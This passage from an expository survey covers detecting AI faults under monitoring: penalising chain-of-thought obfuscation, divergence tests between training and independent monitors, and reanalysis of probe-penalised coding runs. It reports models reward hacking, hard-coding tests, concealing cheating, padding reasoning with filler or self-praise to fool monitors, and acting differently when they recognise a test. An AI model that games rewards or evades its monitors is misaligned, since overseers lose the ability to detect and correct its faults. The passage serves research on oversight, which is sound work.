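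The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The models still hacked in 79% of outputs, compared with 87% before, so the method mostly makes hacking easier to detect rather than less common. The method also caused false alarms. On the judging task, the monitor sometimes flagged correctly trained models for following the description of the correct reward, which called for a near tie "regardless of response quality".

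The descriptions may be more useful to a developer than the second training run. One read, "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." A developer who read that could fix the reward directly, without needing the model to disclose the exploit.

### How training on answers reaches the reasoning

Training a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, even when the rule applied to the outputs is correct. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* that this happens because the same model writes both. If training makes a model less likely to express doubt in its answers, the model may also become less likely to express doubt in its reasoning.

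The way reinforcement learning assigns credit provides a second route. In the method used by Yan and Hewitt, training changes the probability of every token in an attempt, including the reasoning, in proportion to

reward for the attempt − average reward for attempts at the same task

Suppose human raters see only a model's diagnoses and reward the confident ones. If the model gives a confident diagnosis 80% of the time after reasoning that expresses no doubts, and 40% of the time after reasoning that expresses some, the first kind of reasoning is rewarded twice as often. Training will make it more common, even though the raters never see it. If the doubts were justified, the reasoning has lost information that a developer would want.

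Korbak and colleagues worry that seeing a model's reasoning may sway raters. Hiding the reasoning from them would remove only part of the pressure on it. A company could use one model to reason and another to write the answer, so that changes to the second model's weights would not directly affect the first. But if the reasoning model learned from ratings of the final answer, it would still learn to write whatever led to answers that people liked.

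A faulty reward, a length penalty or ratings of the answers alone could also make reasoning less informative during development, so a decline doesn't by itself show that people reading the reasoning caused it.

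## How can a developer tell a corrected model from a corrected explanation?

If the X-ray developer penalises heat on the metal marker and retrains the network, the new heatmap could be clean even if the network still uses the marker in a way that the gradients don't register. Views differ on whether the developer would notice. Schulz expects development to favour faults that escape detection, which would make a clean heatmap weak evidence that the network was corrected. MacDermott thinks a test keeps working as long as it isn't used in training. Researchers who train on explanations have mostly relied on separate measurements of behaviour, as Anwar and colleagues did when they ran hidden tests on their model's programs. On any of these views, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used to make the repair.

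### The divergence test

Hochberg proposes comparing two monitors on the same attempts. The training monitor is the one whose alarms have shaped the model. The independent monitor has influenced neither the training nor the choice between versions of the model. If the independent monitor is better at catching concealed cheating, it should flag more attempts, and the expected difference is

difference in share flagged = (*d*ᵢ − *d*ₜ) × share of attempts with concealed cheating

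where *d*ᵢ and *d*ₜ are the shares of concealed cheating that the independent monitor and the training monitor catch. If the cheating has really stopped, the difference is zero.

In Hochberg's example, the training monitor catches 10% of concealed cheating and the independent monitor catches 60%. Before the penalty, most cheating is open, and the two monitors flag 29% and 30% of attempts respectively. Long after the penalty, 30% of attempts contain concealed cheating. The training monitor flags 3% of attempts and the independent monitor flags 18%, a difference of 15 percentage points. A developer who watched only the training monitor would see alarms fall by about 90%, even though the model still cheats nearly as often.

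With these detection rates, a sample of about 48 attempts gives an 80% chance of finding the difference. If the independent monitor catches only 30% of concealed cheating, the sample must be about 175 attempts. If concealed cheating occurs in only 1% of attempts, Hochberg's formula gives a sample of about 1,400, which is a lot for a person to read but not for a program.

The X-ray developer's training monitor is the heatmap. The independent monitor could be a program that erases the marker from an image and records whether the diagnosis changes. Suppose that before the penalty, the heatmap highlights the marker in 40% of images and erasing the marker changes the diagnosis in 42%. After the penalty, the heatmap highlights it in 2%. If erasing the marker now changes 3% of diagnoses, the penalty has corrected the network, but if it still changes 35%, the penalty has mainly changed the heatmap.

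### When the two monitors mislead

The formula holds only if neither monitor flags honest work and both catch open cheating equally often. Suppose all cheating has stopped, but the independent monitor wrongly flags 16% of honest attempts and the training monitor 1%. The difference is again 15 points, as in the example with concealed cheating. Hochberg therefore wants developers to measure both monitors' error rates first, which requires cases where somebody already knows whether the model cheated. Even a real difference doesn't show that the penalty caused the concealment, because models can conceal things even when trained without a monitor.

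Agreement between the monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement. If both miss the same cheating, the difference between *d*ᵢ and *d*ₜ is zero however much cheating remains. Two gradient-based heatmap methods would therefore make a poor pair. Hochberg recommends monitors that use different evidence, such as one that reads the reasoning and one that runs the code.

Training a model against one monitor can also make other monitors less reliable. Researchers at Aether Research tested this in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming tasks that it could pass by hard-coding the expected answer to a single visible test. In each run, they lowered the reward according to one monitor's suspicion score and tracked what happened to the other monitors. The monitors were a mix of language models and probes.

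They distinguish a monitor that the model has evaded from one that has degraded. An evaded monitor gives cheating a lower suspicion score than it used to. If it still scores cheating above honest work, the developer can lower the alarm threshold and keep using it. A degraded monitor has become worse at telling the two apart, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

In one run, the model began repeating, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect, which completely fooled the weak monitors. A strong monitor not used in training still detected the cheating, but it also rated honest code as suspicious because the model praised that code in the same way. The chance that it would rate a randomly chosen cheating program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%.

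Training against a probe seemed to degrade all the language-model monitors, while training against a strong language model made most other monitors work better. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted even the direction of some of these effects. They tested one model on one kind of task, with few runs per condition, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the results show that keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it still works.

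They also found that monitors tend to degrade gradually. A developer who consults the independent monitor several times during training is more likely to catch the decline than one who waits until the end. But if the developer changes course after each bad result, the monitor begins to influence which model the developer keeps, so it is no longer independent. Hochberg similarly argues that a developer who has used behavioural results to choose between repairs needs a fresh evaluation to judge that choice.

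A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one would expect the opposite. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. A check can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and a fault found only in tests may not appear in use.

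### What low probe scores missed in 266 training runs

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs to see how well a monitor's score had identified good models. The runs come from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained four open models to write programs. All 266 are from the two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models earned reward for passing a visible test and lost some depending on the score from a probe, a small classifier meant to detect signs of deception in their internal activity.

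The researchers kept further tests back, which gives a measure of behaviour:

gap = share of programs that pass the visible test − share that pass all the tests

If 90% of programs pass the visible test and 40% pass every test, the gap is 50 percentage points. A large gap suggests the model has been writing programs to fit the visible test, though ordinary mistakes also contribute.

Hochberg first kept only the runs in which the finished model had a probe score of at most 0.1. He then fed the finished model's programs to the original, untrained model and applied the same probe to that model's activity. This second check avoids the problem that training can change a model's internal representations until the probe no longer detects them. Because both scores come from the same probe, the check is not a divergence test.

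| Runs | Number | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 266 | 150 (56%) | 90 (34%) |
| Low score in the finished model | 119 | 75 (63%) | 47 (39%) |
| Low score in both models | 67 | 33 (49%) | 19 (28%) |

A developer who chose a run with a low score in the finished model would have been slightly more likely to get a large gap than one who picked a run at random. Selecting on the original model's score as well brought the share of large gaps just below average, but it meant discarding three quarters of the runs.

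Part of the trouble was that *The Obfuscation Atlas* used three probes, and the cut-off score of 0.1 didn't mean the same thing on each. In 54 of the runs, a separate penalty had kept the model very close to its original behaviour. All 54 had gaps below 10 points, but 36 of them scored above 0.1, so the cut-off rejected many of the best models. Hochberg then used these 54 runs to set a separate cut-off for each model and probe, and applied those cut-offs to the other 212 runs. The finished model's score still didn't help, since 44% of the runs that passed had gaps above 30 points, compared with 42% of all 212. Requiring a low score in both models cut the share to 21%. He chose these cut-offs after seeing the results, so they would need testing on new runs.

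The same data also contain a finding that favours penalties.

| Weight of the probe penalty | Runs | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 90 minus 4 missing | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

Large gaps became much rarer as the penalty rose, whereas they should have become more common if penalties mostly caused concealment. Little of the change came from models getting worse at passing the visible test, which would also have shrunk the gap. Hochberg compared runs that differed only in the size of the penalty. In 58 of these comparisons, the gap was at least five points smaller with the heavier penalty, and in 56 of those, the share of programs passing every test was also higher.

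These penalties applied throughout training, whereas a developer usually adds one after finding a fault, so the runs don't test that case directly. They do show that a penalty can improve models on average even when a developer can't tell from the penalty score which models improved and would need the hidden tests to find out.

### Checks for each kind of explanation

For a heatmap, the natural check is to change the suspected cue and see whether the predictions change. How the developer removes the cue matters. The gain that Schramowski and colleagues measured depended heavily on the colour they used to fill in the background, so it is worth trying several. Erasing the marker also tests only whether the network relies on that marker. A network that now relies on other clues about the hospital will pass, so the X-ray developer also needs images from a third hospital. A successful repair should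 raise the network's score there, even if it lowers the score at the first two. This check takes the most work when nobody has labelled the outside images. It helps the developer avoid choosing the wrong model, but it doesn't show whether the heatmap is accurate.

Random-model controls run an explanation method on a network with scrambled weights, to guard against choosing a method whose explanations merely look right. They work for attention patterns and feature labels as well as heatmaps and need only computing time, but a method that passes may still be a poor one.

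A developer can check a feature's label by altering the feature itself. Suppose the developer sets a feature labeled "deception" to zero while the model answers 200 questions, and false answers fall from 30% to 10%. If zeroing randomly chosen features of similar strength also lowers false answers to 12%, most of the drop comes from disturbing the model at all and gives little support to the label. This comparison matters because Korznikov and colleagues could steer a model almost as well with a partly random set of features as with a trained one. Altering features helps protect both the method and the reported result because it tests whether a label describes something the model uses.

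A developer can test written reasoning more directly by cutting the text short or putting a mistake in it, then letting the model finish. In the example about eggs, the developer could change "36 minus 5 is 31" to "36 minus 5 is 30". If the model answers 30, its answer depends on the text. If it still answers 31, the answer may not depend on the text, or the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it silently. One edit can't show which happened, so the developer needs many edits of different kinds, each with several runs.

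Such a check also loses its value once it becomes part of the reward. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a coding model with a penalty calculated by cutting its reasoning short. The penalty was larger the earlier the model had settled on its final answer, because a model that plans to cheat on these tasks can decide to at once. In all six runs the typical score fell to zero, as intended. But the share of outputs that cheated ranged from 9% to 94%, and runs that differed only in random seed ended up at both extremes. Some models had learned to open with generic planning and filler, so the decision to cheat came after the cut. Only tests kept out of training distinguished the runs.

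### Selection inside the check

The developer can also change the prompt instead of the reasoning. One group of tests in OpenAI's monitorability suite runs a problem repeatedly with and without an addition, such as a hint towards a wrong answer, and checks whether a monitor can see the addition's influence in the reasoning. The test makes sense only for problems where the addition changed the model's behaviour, so somebody has to select those problems.

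Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how this selection distorted their own results. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer half the time whether or not it sees the hint. With 30 runs with the hint and 30 without, the two rates will differ noticeably by chance on some problems. A rule that keeps only clearly positive effects will include about one such problem in 40, and each of those will appear to have an effect of roughly 25 percentage points or more. Guan and colleagues call these survivors "p-hacked". To correct for this, they split the runs at random, use one part to decide whether to include a problem, and calculate the result from the other part. The chance differences that got a problem included then don't inflate the result.

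In an earlier analysis, monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to fall late in a large training run, which looked like evidence of harm. The correction showed that the fall came from noise. With split samples, too few problems showed a real effect after about step 600 for the test to be meaningful. OpenAI applied the new method to results for several released models and says it will also report monitorability for future reasoning models.

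A developer of an X-ray model could apply the same rule with almost no extra work, by choosing a network using heatmaps from one set of patients and reporting heatmaps from another. The reported heatmaps would then not benefit from the chosen network having looked good by chance on the first set. Any systematic fault in the heatmaps would remain, because it would appear in both sets.

### Fixing the method beforehand

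Psychologists adopted preregistration in response to the problem that Simmons and colleagues exposed. It means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting the data. The X-ray developer could record in advance the heatmap method, the baseline, the colour scale, the 50 images to inspect and what would count as a pass. Anyone who read the plan could then see if the developer switched to occlusion after a disappointing result.

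Preregistration helps prevent developers from choosing an explanation method after seeing the results and, if the plan is public, from reporting results selectively. It does little to stop them from retraining the model until the chosen method gives a good picture. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration lengthens projects and that researchers find it stressful but recommend it overall. It adds that AI research venues don't require it. When debugging, developers often don't know what to look for until they have looked, so planning the final check is more realistic than planning every inspection.

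*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices that researchers would have to settle in advance, including the model, the prompts, the sampling settings and what to report. Hochberg's reanalysis was careful but fell well short of this. He wrote his plan after a trial with 12 runs and after reading the original study's conclusions, but before calculating the full results. He later changed which runs to include. He says that the analysis was not preregistered and that he can't prove the outcome didn't influence the change, so readers at least know how much freedom he had.

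### Recording and reporting every version

A version log records each model and explanation the developer inspected, with the settings and the reason for keeping or dropping it. It mainly protects the reported result, because readers must know how many candidates there were to allow for selection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to psychology's explicit corrections for multiple comparisons as an example to follow. The simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of attempts. After 20 versions, the threshold would be 0.0025, and the comparison with random networks would need 400 random copies instead of 20.

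The log has to include the software. Hochberg reran 351 of his simulations with the same random seeds on a different kind of computer, and in six the model ended up favouring a different action. Logs take storage and staff time, and a company may not want outsiders to see them.

Records can also show whether a check was held out. According to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's automated search of past training runs found accidental grading of chains of thought in models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. A company can run such a search only if it has kept records of what each grader could read.

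Reporting the discarded explanations goes a step further than keeping them, though it protects only the reported result. For the ten retrained networks, a developer would print all ten heatmaps, nine of them unflattering. This takes little space but weakens the developer's case, so developers are unlikely to do it unless a reviewer insists. Hochberg mentions 80 simulations that he stopped early and left out of his figures, and says what they showed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track and disclose unexpected behaviour, and came with six reports covering the previous six months, but it covers faults in models rather than explanations that somebody inspected and dropped.

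### A reader who hasn't seen the earlier versions

A developer who has looked at nine bad heatmaps is likely to welcome the tenth. A colleague who sees only the tenth doesn't have that reason to favor it, and neither does one who sees all ten in random order without knowing which is supposed to be the success. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a similar safeguard when their annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing which sets were random.

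A second reading is more useful with new images. In the earlier example of ten equally flawed networks, the one that looked best showed heat on the lung in about 67% of 20 heatmaps. A second reader with 20 new heatmaps from that network would find heat on the lung in about 50%. The second reading helps keep the reported result from being inflated and, if a bad reading can stop a release, helps keep a flawed model from being released. Each second reading takes the time of an expert who is new to the project, so the same expert can't do it again for a later version.

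AI companies have started to get independent readers through outside review, though these readers are not always fresh. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of the accidental grading before publication. The reviewer at first struggled to judge the main claims because the draft left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. The reviewer still thought the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

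Giving reviewers more access takes more staff time. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. Among other things, they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting oversight and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Apollo Research may publicly describe the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they capture deception and reward hacking. Reviewers who follow a model through training can see choices that a finished report would leave out, but they also see the earlier versions, so someone else would have to do the fresh reading at the end.
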